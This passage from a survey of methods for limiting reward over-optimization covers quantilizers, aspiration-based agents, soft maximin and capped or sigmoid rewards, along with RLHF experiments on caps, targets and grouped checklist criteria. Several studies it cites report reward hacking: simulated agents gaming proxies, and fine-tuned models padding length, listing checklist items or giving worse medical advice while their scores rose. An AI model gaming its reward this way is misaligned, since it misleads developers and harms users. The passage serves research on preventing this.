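| Agent | Chance of an exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected damage | Score minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.1% | 11.1 | 1 | 10.1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 20.8 | 10 | 10.8 |
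| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 28 | 100 | −72 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

At q = 0.1 the damage is exactly ten times the base level, the maximum under the guarantee, and the quantilizer is only slightly better than imitating a person. A smaller q does much worse. Choosing q well therefore requires some idea of how common and how harmful the exploits are.

MIRI also proposes the method as a response to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer. If a person would build one once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer would build one at most once in 100,000. But the protection is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens when a quantilizer makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps and people take each step 10% of the time, so they complete the plan once in 100,000 attempts. If each step has the highest expected utility when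 its turn comes, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one step at a time always completes the plan. Quantilizing over complete plans would limit the chance to at most 1 in 10,000.

Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used to study over-optimization, has a similar guarantee. An answer can win only if it is among the n samples, so its probability rises by a factor of at most n. Picking the best of 10 answers therefore has the same bound on expected cost as a 0.1-quantilizer. At the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues reached, the bound gives no practical protection.

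*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee applies. It divides an action's real value into the proxy score and a hidden part that the proxy misses. Quantilization offers the best guarantee of any strategy if the hidden part has an upper limit, but the guarantee disappears if there is no limit. For example, suppose 1% of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 9,900 and the rest have a hidden harm of 100. The person's average is 0, but if the beneficial actions have low proxy scores, a quantilizer never picks them and loses 100 each time. Larger hidden benefits and harms can make this loss arbitrarily large.

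Carey then ran simulations in three games, each with a proxy that an agent could game.

| Task | Proxy reward | Real goal | Recorded attempts by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Stay upright and move forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

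The quantilizers learned to imitate only the attempts with the highest proxy rewards, while an imitator learned from all the attempts. A third group of agents used ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy, and all of them gamed it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

The quantilizers achieved more of the real goal than the maximizers in all three games, but their results against plain imitation were mixed. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q were not much better. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee. One possible reason is that the agents only approximated the ideal quantilizer, since they learned from a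 limited number of attempts. The simulations support limiting how far an agent departs from human behavior, but they give less support for quantilization as a way to improve on that behavior.

### Aiming for a range of results

A quantilizer still prefers higher expected utility, within limits. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed agents that have no quantity to maximize. The user specifies a set of acceptable results on several measures, and the agent must keep its expected totals within that set. For example, a shopper might need to buy ten oranges or apples, in any combination, for at most €1 each. Spending less is no better, and buying eleven items fails just as buying nine does.

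The method needs a model of an environment that has a finite number of situations and never returns to an earlier one. The agent uses the model to work out which expected totals it can still reach from each situation. With many measures, the exact set of reachable totals has a complicated shape, so the agent uses a simpler shape inside it, such as a triangle for two measures, whose corners are the expected totals of a few reference policies.

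At each step the agent picks one candidate action by any rule the designers like, plus some corrective actions that pull the expected totals in different directions. It then chooses randomly among all of these, giving the first action as much probability as possible while keeping the average inside the acceptable set. After acting, it works out a new target for the resulting situation.

Suppose an agent has a target of 5 on a single measure. Action A allows expected totals from 0 to 4, and action B allows expected totals from 6 to 10. The agent can toss a coin to choose between them and aim for 3 after A or 7 after B, which averages 5. If it takes B, it is equally likely to reach a situation where totals from 5 to 9 are possible or one where totals from 7 to 11 are possible. The target of 7 was a quarter of the way up B's range, so the agent aims a quarter of the way up the new range, at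 6 or 8, which averages the required 7. Repeating this calculation at every step guarantees that the agent meets its original target on average.

This guarantee covers only averages. The corners of the region are extreme policies, so an agent that can reach totals from 0 to 10 could average 5 by maximizing half the time and minimizing the other half. To make such behavior less likely, Dima and colleagues use the remaining freedom in choosing actions to apply additional safety criteria that favor conservative behavior. The design does remove one of the pressures in Armstrong's argument, because a successor that maximized the totals would miss the target.

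### Levels that cannot be reached

Satisficing can also fail to stop an agent if the standard is too high. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of paying a reward. It gives each option the value

share of past trials × (average reward so far − aspiration level)

and picks the option with the highest value. When an option meets the level, its value is positive and grows as the agent uses it more, so the agent tends to stay with it. When every option falls short, all the values are negative, and the options with the fewest trials look best. The agent then explores.

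Consider two options that pay off 60% and 40% of the time, and suppose the agent's averages have become accurate.

| Aspiration level | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Can settle on either option, because both are good enough |
| 0.5 | Settles on the better option |
| 0.9 | Never settles, and picks the worse option 37.5% of the time |

At a level of 0.9, the shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.5, and the values are equal when the agent has spent 62.5% of its trials on the better option. The agent keeps returning to this split and loses an average of 0.075 per trial compared with always choosing the better option. In their simulations, Shinriki and colleagues reduced such losses by having the agent adjust its level as evidence came in, as Simon had suggested.

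In the middle row of the table, the acceptable level falls between the best and second-best results. Only the best option passes, so satisficing is the same as maximizing. A developer who sets a demanding floor for a reward aspect may therefore get a maximizer, or an agent that never stops searching.

### Thresholds and smooth trade-offs

Some simulated agents use a threshold for only one aspect. Low-impact agents have a main task and a safety objective, which is to disturb everything else as little as possible. Peter Vamplew and colleagues have tested such agents with thresholded lexicographic ordering. The agent first compares actions by safety, up to a set threshold, and compares them by performance only if they tie on safety. Performance has no threshold, so the agent satisfices on safety but still maximizes performance on its task.

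Below the threshold, the rule allows no trade-off. If no action reaches the threshold, the agent prefers a slightly safer action that achieves nothing to one that completes the task. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert therefore propose a softer rule, soft maximin, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. It gives diminishing credit for gains on each objective and exponentially growing penalties for losses, then combines the results.

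One function with this shape is log(1 + x) for a gain of x and 1 − exp(x) for a loss of x. Suppose one action achieves 2 points of performance and does no damage, while another achieves 30 points and does 1 point of damage. The first scores 1.10 and the second scores 3.434 − 1.718 ≈ 1.72, so the agent accepts the small loss. A threshold of zero damage would have ruled out the second action. If that action did 3 points of damage, the penalty would be 19.1, and it would need about 580 million points of performance to score higher than the first. The penalty is then close to a veto, but the agent can still rank actions sensibly when all of them do some damage.

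Smith and colleagues compared an agent that uses a smooth trade-off with one that uses a threshold in BreakableBottles, a small simulated task in which an agent delivers bottles and can break them. The agent with the smooth trade-off solved the task faster. They also report that their method sometimes did better on the safety objective itself. These are toy problems, so the result is weak evidence about which rule would be safer for an agent with many more ways to cause harm. The difficulties they list include how to put the objectives on comparable scales and the possibility that an agent with conflicting objectives would try to change or remove one of them. An agent with many cautious objectives might also never act, although it could then ask a person for help.

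A reader of their essay asked whether this was just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. As far as the agent's incentives go, it is, because an agent that combines its objectives nonlinearly is still maximizing, though it maximizes something different. The reader saw other advantages in keeping the scores separate, since people can inspect them and can change the combining rule while the agent is running.

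### Bounded rewards and unbounded agents

Whether a designer applies a limit to each step or to the whole task also matters. With the function above, the penalty for losing 3 points in one step is 19.1, but the total penalty for losing 1 point in each of three steps, scored separately, is only 5.2. Caps have the same problem. An agent that can earn at most 1 point per step can still earn 1,000 points in 1,000 steps, so it gains by prolonging the task. To limit the total, the designer has to cap the score for the whole task.

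A bounded reward restricts an agent when something also ties the agent to its starting behavior. Suppose a developer trains a language model on a reward between 0 and 1 with a KL penalty of strength β. If training reaches its optimum, no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was at the start. For β = 0.5 this factor is 7.4, a tighter limit than a 0.1-quantilizer's. For β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, which allows a rare exploit to become common.

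These calculations, like Armstrong's argument, assume an agent that pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote down. But training only makes rewarded behavior more likely, and the same behavior can come from different goals. If every training task ended once the agent had made ten parts, an agent trying to make ten parts and an agent trying to make as many as possible would earn the same reward, so training could produce either one.

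Language models can also lose track of a bounded goal during a task. In the BioBlue tests by Pihlakas and co-authors (2025), language models had to hold quantities at set points, where too much was as bad as too little. They sometimes began maximizing without limit, although the task gave them no reason to. A target in the reward either gives no credit for excess or penalizes it, but only behavioral tests can show whether the agent stops at the target.

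## Fine-tuning experiments with caps, targets and minimum levels

Several research groups have fine-tuned language models on rewards with caps, targets or minimum levels and measured the quality of the answers. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, ran the most direct test of whether targets prevent over-optimization. They located the proxy points of two aspects, trained a model to stop there and compared it with one trained on a weighted sum.

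### Locating the proxy points

The experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog collection. The reward had two aspects, METEOR and an intent score. METEOR measures how closely a reply's wording matches the line a person wrote, with credit for synonyms. The intent score is 1 if a classifier finds that the reply has the same purpose as the person's line, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

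Human ratings would have cost too much, so Moskovitz and colleagues treated the average of six other automatic metrics as the true quality. Three measured overlap with the real line, and three measured the diversity of the text. The researchers looked for metrics whose average would fall when training pushed METEOR or intent too far. The experiment can therefore compare remedies for over-optimization, but it doesn't show how often over-optimization occurs or whether people would have liked the replies.

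To find the proxy points, they trained models on either the METEOR score or the intent score alone, without a KL penalty, and tracked true quality. In both cases, quality rose, peaked and fell. Using the METEOR score at one peak and the intent score at the other as joint targets can overshoot the best quality, because the two scores are correlated and training on one also changes the other. Suppose quality peaks when the two scores add up to 9, and training on either score also raises the other at half the rate. Starting from 0, training on the first score alone reaches the peak at 6 and 3, and training on the second alone reaches it at 3 and 6. Targets of 6 and 6 would add up to 12, which is 3 points past the peak.

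The researchers therefore fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores. Its highest point was at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, a combination that no run had reached. In a later comparison, these joint targets gave better results than targets set at the two separate peaks.

### Training toward the targets

Moskovitz and colleagues then compared several ways of using the two scores, all with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

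| Method | What training aims for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The highest total, with a KL penalty | Lower quality than the two best methods |
| Squared distance | The smallest weighted total of squared distances from the targets | Lower quality than the two best methods |
| Upper limits | The highest total, with neither aspect above its target | Stayed below the targets, but training was unstable |
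| Minimum levels | Closeness to the starting model, with both aspects at or above their targets | Nearly the best quality, though intent kept rising past its target |
| Equality | Closeness to the starting model, with both aspects exactly at their targets | The best quality by a small margin |

The last two methods don't need fixed weights. The algorithm learns a weight for each aspect during training and combines them as

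(2 − w₁ − w₂) × closeness to the starting model + w₁ × METEOR + w₂ × intent

An aspect's weight rises while its average score is below the target and falls while the average is above it. For example, if intent averages 0.44 and its target is 0.48, its weight keeps rising until the average reaches the target. Under the minimum-level method, each weight stays between 0 and 1. Once an aspect passes its target, its weight can fall to 0, but training doesn't push its score back down, and the score may keep rising because improving the other aspect also raises it. Under the equality method, a weight can fall as low as −1, and training lowers the aspect's score while its weight is negative.

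The researchers used ten trial runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points, so each approach had the same tuning budget. They also trained the weighted-sum and equality models for three times as long as planned, and the equality model's quality was steadier. Fixed weights suit only the training length they were tuned for. Stopping a weighted-sum run early is a remedy that takes less compute, but the aspects can reach their proxy points at different times, and in that case no single stopping point suits them all.

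With both targets set 10% lower, quality improved faster at first but leveled off too soon. Raising both by 10% instead made the KL term ineffective, and training over-optimized the two aspects. This happened because both weights climb to 1 when the targets are out of reach, which removes the KL term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

The squared-distance method has the same difficulty as a weighted sum, because someone still has to choose the weights. It may also have failed because the published pseudocode applies the penalty to each reply's own score, which for intent is either 0 or 1. The squared distance from 0.48 is 0.23 if the intent doesn't match and 0.27 if it does. The penalty is therefore smallest when no reply matches, so it cannot hold the average at 0.48. The learned weights avoid this problem because they respond to the average score. But as with Safe RLHF,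 keeping the average on target guarantees little about any particular answer.

Moskovitz and colleagues note that every method they tested needs some access to true quality, and call for tests with more aspects and in more domains.

### Different answers with the same proxy score

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the equality method on a larger model, with less success. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, following the gold-and-proxy design of Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 8 billion parameters, and the three proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion. To set the target, they ran ordinary PPO several times, noted the proxy score at which the gold score peaked in each run, and used the most cautious of these scores.

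Training held the proxy score close to the target, but the gold score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that a proxy threshold alone may not be enough to mark where over-optimization begins. Many different answers can earn the same proxy score, and training can keep moving among them. The equality method should in theory settle on the answers closest to the starting model, but the learned weights can make training unstable. Answer length also varied unpredictably, more than under any other method compared.

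The researchers traced the errors to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They called an answer "unsupported" if it contained a word or word fragment that would have been extremely improbable at that point in the training data. In three runs of ordinary PPO, the proxy and the gold model agreed on which of two answers was better for 72% to 76% of pairs without unsupported answers, but for only 58% to 62% of the other pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on.

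A proxy point found in one run therefore applies only to the kinds of answers that run produced. If another method reaches the same score with stranger answers, their true quality can be lower. Dai and colleagues' own method, which leaves the reward uncapped and instead assigns a very low value to unsupported words, achieved the highest gold scores with all three proxies.

They also ran a test in which GPT-4o judged the answers instead of a gold model. Their method beat the starting model in 62% of comparisons, while ordinary PPO beat it in 47%. A third method, which scores each answer by the lowest of several reward models' scores, beat it in 52%. This method applies the minimum rule to several measurements of the same quality. It prevented a decline but brought little improvement. The test did not include the equality method.

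Dai and colleagues had reason to favor their own method, and they changed how the equality method limits its weights. Their reward also had only one aspect, so the experiment shows a weakness of targets on learned scores but doesn't test how well targets balance several aspects.

### Rewards that level off

Developers can also let the reward flatten as a score rises, instead of holding the score at a target. The log-sigmoid reward does this for each aspect and favors answers that are good on all of them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested it on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained two reward models with 220 million parameters each and varied the strength of the KL penalty to get models at different distances from the starting model. A larger reward model, not used in training, judged the answers.

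The first experiments trained on one aspect at a time, so the combining rule had no influence. The references were the 85th percentile for helpfulness and a stock refusal for harmlessness. At every distance, the log-sigmoid reward produced better answers than the raw reward, and a second judge, a larger PaLM 2 model, gave the same result. The log-sigmoid reward also produced fewer answers with extremely high or very low scores.

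The models also learned some tricks from the raw reward. Those trained for helpfulness formatted more of their answers as lists, and those trained for harmlessness often told people to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Such advice became the dominant type of answer once the models had moved far from their starting point. Both habits were much less common under the log-sigmoid reward.

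When combining the two aspects, the researchers used somewhat lower references because satisfying both at once is harder. In reinforcement learning, the helpfulness reference was the 75th percentile. They compared the log-sigmoid sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. An answer counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both aspects. The log-sigmoid reward had a higher success rate both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers instead picked the best of up to 191 sampled answers.

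This gain has two sources. Close to the starting model there is little over-optimization, so Wang and colleagues attribute the gain there mainly to requiring both qualities. Consistent with this, the answers' scores on the two aspects were closer together than with the weighted sum, which often produced a high score on one and a low score on the other. Far from the starting model, the weighted sum's success rate fell and the gain became much larger, which suggests that leveling off also limits over-optimization. No run on both aspects tested either feature alone, so how much each contributed remains uncertain. The main judge was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models and may have shared some of their errors.

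Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a similar reward without the logarithm:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

As before, r and r_ref are the scores of the answer and the reference. The method is called Preference As Reward because the reward is the estimated chance that people would prefer the answer to the reference. This reward behaves much like the log-sigmoid reward for good answers but not for bad ones. If an answer scores 4 points below the reference, one more point adds about 0.97 to the log-sigmoid reward but only about 0.03 to the sigmoid reward. The log-sigmoid therefore pushes hardest to improve the worst answers, while the sigmoid pushes hardest to improve answers that score about the same as the reference, as most do when training begins.

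Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, using PPO and one learned reward. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers. The table shows part of their results after one pass through the data. The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval 2.0 instructions on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, adjusted for answer length. The MT-Bench score is the judge's rating, out of 10, of the model's answers in a set of conversations.

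| Reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model, and so did clipping, even though clipping limits the reward. The likely reason is that the limits followed the average score, and a cap protects the model only if it stays fixed while scores rise. With moving limits, an answer of average quality always earned the full reward for a further improvement, however high the average had climbed. Rescaling also uses moving limits, but each extra point earns less as the range of scores widens. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues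 capped the reward at a fixed level of 5, which lowered the proxy score and raised the win rate.

The log-sigmoid reward did worse here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It still avoided the collapse and improved the MT-Bench score, but its adjusted win rate ended slightly below the starting model's. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have limits at both ends, because extreme rewards disturb the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. The log-sigmoid reward has no lower limit, so a few terrible answers can produce extremely negative rewards.

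If that explanation is right, part of the benefit comes from more stable training and has little to do with errors in the proxy. Fu and colleagues also compared the sigmoid with the raw score on four models with up to 9 billion parameters. The sigmoid helped with PPO and another algorithm that uses a critic, but made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic.

GRPO's rescaling of rewards may also weaken a soft cap. Suppose four answers to a prompt score 4 points above the reference and four score 6 points above it. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.982 and 0.998, which are almost equal. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the lower-scoring answers end up one standard deviation below the average and the higher-scoring answers one above, as they would with the raw scores. A hard cap at 4 would make all eight rewards equal, so the group would have no effect on training.

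*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compares a hard cap with a reward that rises in an S-shaped curve around a threshold. The cap reduced exploitation of the reward model, but it also erased the differences between acceptable answers and better ones. In some cases the results were worse than with no cap.

### Choosing a threshold for a learned score

A developer cannot choose a threshold for a learned score the way a tire engineer chooses a minimum abrasion index. Researchers have tried searching for the threshold during training, deriving it from the starting model's answers, and checking the scores against a judge.

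Moskovitz and colleagues tried the search to avoid the ten preliminary runs. It starts with three pairs of targets close to the starting model's scores. It trains toward each pair, measures true quality and replaces the worst pair with a new guess on the far side of the other two. One run of 256,000 steps produced a good model, whereas finding the proxy points first and then training took about 1.4 million steps. The search sometimes settled on a local optimum instead of the best targets. The range of achievable targets was also small, so the first guesses had a fair chance of being good.

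The search also beat a weighted sum with three aspects, and used a third as many training steps. However, the third aspect was BLEU, a measure of word overlap that had also counted toward true quality in the main experiment. Rewarding it directly makes over-optimization less likely.

Wang and colleagues set the reference for each prompt at the 75th percentile of the scores of the starting model's own answers. To estimate it for new prompts, they sampled 64 answers to each of many prompts, scored them and trained two small models to predict the average and the spread of the scores. The 75th percentile is roughly the average plus 0.7 standard deviations, so if the starting model's answers to a prompt average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the reference is 2.7.

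The gain depended on setting the reference separately for each prompt. With a reference of 0 for every prompt, the log-sigmoid reward produced less helpful answers than the raw score did. A fixed threshold can be far too easy for some prompts and too hard for others. Subtracting the reference without flattening the curve made no difference, so both steps were necessary.

A threshold is easier to interpret when the scores have been checked against a judge. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) reports such a check for harmlessness. The researchers generated answers to safety-related prompts, scored them with a reward model and divided the scores, which ran from −36 to 0, into six equal ranges. GPT-4 then judged which answers were harmless. The share judged harmless rose with the score and exceeded 90% for scores above −12.

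A developer could therefore use −12 as the floor for harmlessness, but up to one in ten answers above it may still be harmful. Each range contained the same number of answers, so the share of harmful answers in actual use depends on how often the model's scores land just above the floor. Training or search that aims at the floor can change that share. Dai and colleagues' experiment suggests that a threshold suited to a model's ordinary answers may not work once optimization has made the answers unusual, so developers would need to repeat the check during training.

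### Minimum levels while the model writes

This check was meant to support SITAlign, which applies Simon's idea of satisficing without further training. SITAlign maximizes one aspect, such as helpfulness, while keeping the others above set minimum levels. These levels apply as the model generates text, so a user or developer can change them at any time.

For each new word or word fragment, SITAlign takes ten candidates from the language model. It estimates how an answer that continues with each candidate would eventually score on each aspect, by having a model complete the answer and then scoring the result. It then chooses among the candidates with probabilities proportional to

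starting probability × exp((helpfulness + λ × harmlessness) / β)

where β controls how far the choices can depart from the starting model. The weight λ is 0 if the expected harmlessness is already above the floor, and larger if the floor would otherwise be missed. Calculating λ exactly at every step would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximation. The floor applies to the expected score over possible continuations, which means that an individual answer can still end up below it.

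The researchers compared SITAlign with MOD, a method that also combines several aspects during writing but uses a weighted sum. Each method's score was how often GPT-4 judged its answers to be at least as good as the starting model's. SITAlign beat MOD on helpfulness by 22.3% while meeting its floor for harmlessness. When humor was the secondary aspect, the gain in helpfulness was about 10%. SITAlign also did better in a third test, on summaries with a floor for faithfulness to the source.

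However, MOD scored higher on the secondary aspects. SITAlign gained helpfulness by giving up harmlessness above the floor, so its advantage depends on whether the floor was high enough. The researchers set the floor at the level where answers matched or beat the starting model's harmlessness in half of the comparisons, which is a modest standard for safety. Raising the floor reduced helpfulness. It also increased harmlessness at first, but then stopped improving it, which is some evidence that further increases in the harmlessness score had little value.

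SITAlign does not cap the aspect it maximizes, so a faulty helpfulness score could still lead to bad responses. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves the question of whether satisficing reduces over-optimization to future research.

### Length as a target

Length is easier to control because a count of tokens (words or parts of words) has a known meaning and the user can state the desired number. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve math problems using a requested amount of reasoning. They added an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000, to each problem. The first version of the reward has a two-sided target:

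reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

The reward is an ordinary weighted sum of correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a length score that peaks at the requested length. An answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, so running over by that much increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 30 percentage points. A right answer earns more than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length unless it misses the target by over 3,333 tokens. Correctness therefore usually matters more than length, although a model that cannot solve a problem still gains by getting the length right.

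The second version treats the requested length as a maximum:

reward = correctness × clip(α × (requested length − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the length score between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a right answer gets 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter, 1 if it is at least 1,667 tokens shorter, and 0 if it is at least 1,667 tokens over. The two scores are now multiplied, so a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length.

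The first version's accuracy was about 1 percentage point below that of the same model trained without length control. The second version matched that model because it could use fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones. An older method cuts reasoning off at the limit or inserts the word "Wait" to prolong it. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, Aggarwal and Welleck's models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than that method.

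On math problems, the average answer length was within about 3% of the requested length. Individual answers could miss by more, because answers that are too long and too short cancel out in the average, but most were close. The model followed the target less closely on general-knowledge and reasoning tests that were not part of the training, where the error was 20% to 40%.

At least one company has used both rewards to train its own reasoning model. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact target and then about 100 with the maximum, for budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

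Yuan and colleagues added the scores in the training run where accuracy collapsed, so a short, well-formatted wrong answer earned two thirds of the maximum. The second L1 reward multiplies scores instead, so the same answer would earn nothing. The models, data and length rules also differed, so the two experiments don't show how much of the difference in results is due to multiplication.

### Weights that follow progress

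Some newer methods still sum the aspects and set no targets, but they shift weight away from aspects that no longer need it. Yuan and colleagues (2026) give an aspect more weight if its average score is below the average across all aspects, if its score fluctuates or if it has stopped improving. They multiply these three signals, so an aspect that shows all of them gets the most weight. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also adjusts weights according to how close each aspect is to saturation. It uses rewards for correct answers, length and format in math, and for passing tests and running without errors in code.

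These methods resemble the learned weights of Moskovitz and colleagues, but they measure each aspect against the others or its own progress instead of a fixed target. They don't require finding a proxy point, but an aspect can keep its weight after reaching an adequate level simply because the others score higher. If an aspect's proxy is faulty, a low score on it increases the training pressure to raise that score.

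In the new results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, adaptive weights gave the highest average math accuracy of the four methods but the lowest format and length scores. Accuracy was 37.5% with fixed weights, 60.7% with adaptive weights, and 43.5% and 51.2% with two simpler methods that each adjust the weights using a single signal. Despite having the lowest accuracy, the model trained with fixed weights did better on the plain average of accuracy, format and length, which is the measure implied by those weights. It scored 75.4, compared with 66.8 for adaptive weights. Adaptive weights are better only if accuracy matters more than format and length, as it surely does in mathematics. A developer who already knows this could express it directly by giving accuracy a larger weight or requiring a correct answer before the other aspects count.

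A similar trade-off appeared when the same model had to answer questions and cite sources. On a set of questions that call for long explanations, fixed weights raised the citation score from 39.0 to 44.6 but lowered correctness from 22.2 to 18.0.

The collapse in mathematics did not occur with every model. Fixed weights raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base from 8.5% to 15.9%, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6%. Both brought format and length scores to about 97%.

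## Experiments on combining checklist criteria

Most of the fine-tuning experiments compared methods that differed in several ways at once. Checklists allow a cleaner test because researchers can keep the criteria identical and change only the rule that combines the judge's verdicts, but few have done so. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes only one of the 19 methods in its overview as multiplying its scores, and that method judges math and coding solutions step by step.

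Two studies from 2026 directly compared rules for combining criteria, and their results conflict. In one, training on a weighted sum made a model's medical answers much worse, and requiring groups of criteria to be met together reversed part of the decline. In the other, plain weighted sums beat both a veto and a minimum rule on all three models tested.

### Higher scores and worse medical answers

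In the medical experiment described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions whose checklists usually had 20 to 30 criteria. The reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met. Training ran for 300 steps of GRPO, with eight answers per question and no KL penalty.

The researchers measured results in two ways, both using HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Rubric coverage is the weighted share of criteria an answer meets on a checklist specific to the conversation, so it resembles the training reward. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular user, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly. It uses separate criteria that reflect a consensus of physicians and played no part in training.

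Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

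A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria. Its agreement with physicians' own verdicts was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, though it did worse on complex answers. The size of the drop depends heavily on the judge, but the score fell with all three. It fell from 78.0 to 69.8 with a model from the same family as the training judge, and from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna. In blind comparisons without any checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

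### Groups of criteria that must hold together

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to divide each checklist into two to five groups before training. In medicine, the groups follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding what happens next. A group succeeds only if all its criteria are met, a rule known as conjunctive aggregation. The training reward is the total weight of the successful groups.

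One training question, from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, had 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Under the weighted sum, an answer could earn 8 points just for stating that the pain followed an accident. ProRubric sorted the criteria into emergency recognition (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20), and an answer earned either all of a group's points or none.

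Each group's description also ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit. In this example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The clauses cover faults that no criterion forbids, such as recommending a needless high-risk test. An answer can offset an ordinary deduction by adding more material, but it cannot regain the credit that a failure clause removes.

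Grouping changes what each criterion is worth. Its marginal pay is no longer fixed at its share of the total weight. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward now rises with the chance of meeting a criterion at the rate

marginal pay = (group's share of the total weight) × (product of the chances of meeting the group's other criteria)

Suppose a group of three criteria has 40% of the weight, and the model meets them 90%, 90% and 20% of the time. In a sum with equal weights, meeting any one of them adds 0.13 to the reward. With grouping, meeting the difficult criterion adds 0.32 on average and meeting either easy one adds 0.07, so grouping, like the geometric mean, gives the most reward for improving the weakest criterion. But if the model meets two of the three only 20% of the time, meeting either of those two adds just 0.07, about half as much as in the sum. Grouping therefore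 strengthens the incentive to finish a nearly complete group and weakens the incentive to start on one that is far from complete.

The training records don't confirm that this incentive caused the difference. The model completed groups that lacked only one criterion more often than groups that lacked several, but the same happened under the weighted sum.

### Testing the reward before training

A developer can check some of these incentives without training a model. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to imitate what trained models do, then recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. The table compares the weighted sum, the same criteria grouped with their wording unchanged, and ProRubric, which also rewrites each group as a single description with a failure clause.

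| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer gains far more by mentioning one extra item than it loses by dropping its most important advice. Grouping removes the gain from mentioning items, and ProRubric lowers the answer's score for the needless test.

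No version lowers the score much when an answer loses the key advice. With grouped criteria, the score changes no more than it does when the answer is paraphrased. A likely reason is that many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group that contained the advice, so removing the advice could not lower the score for that group any further.

### Which changes helped

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with many versions of the reward, three times each. The criteria kept their original wording except in the ProRubric rows.

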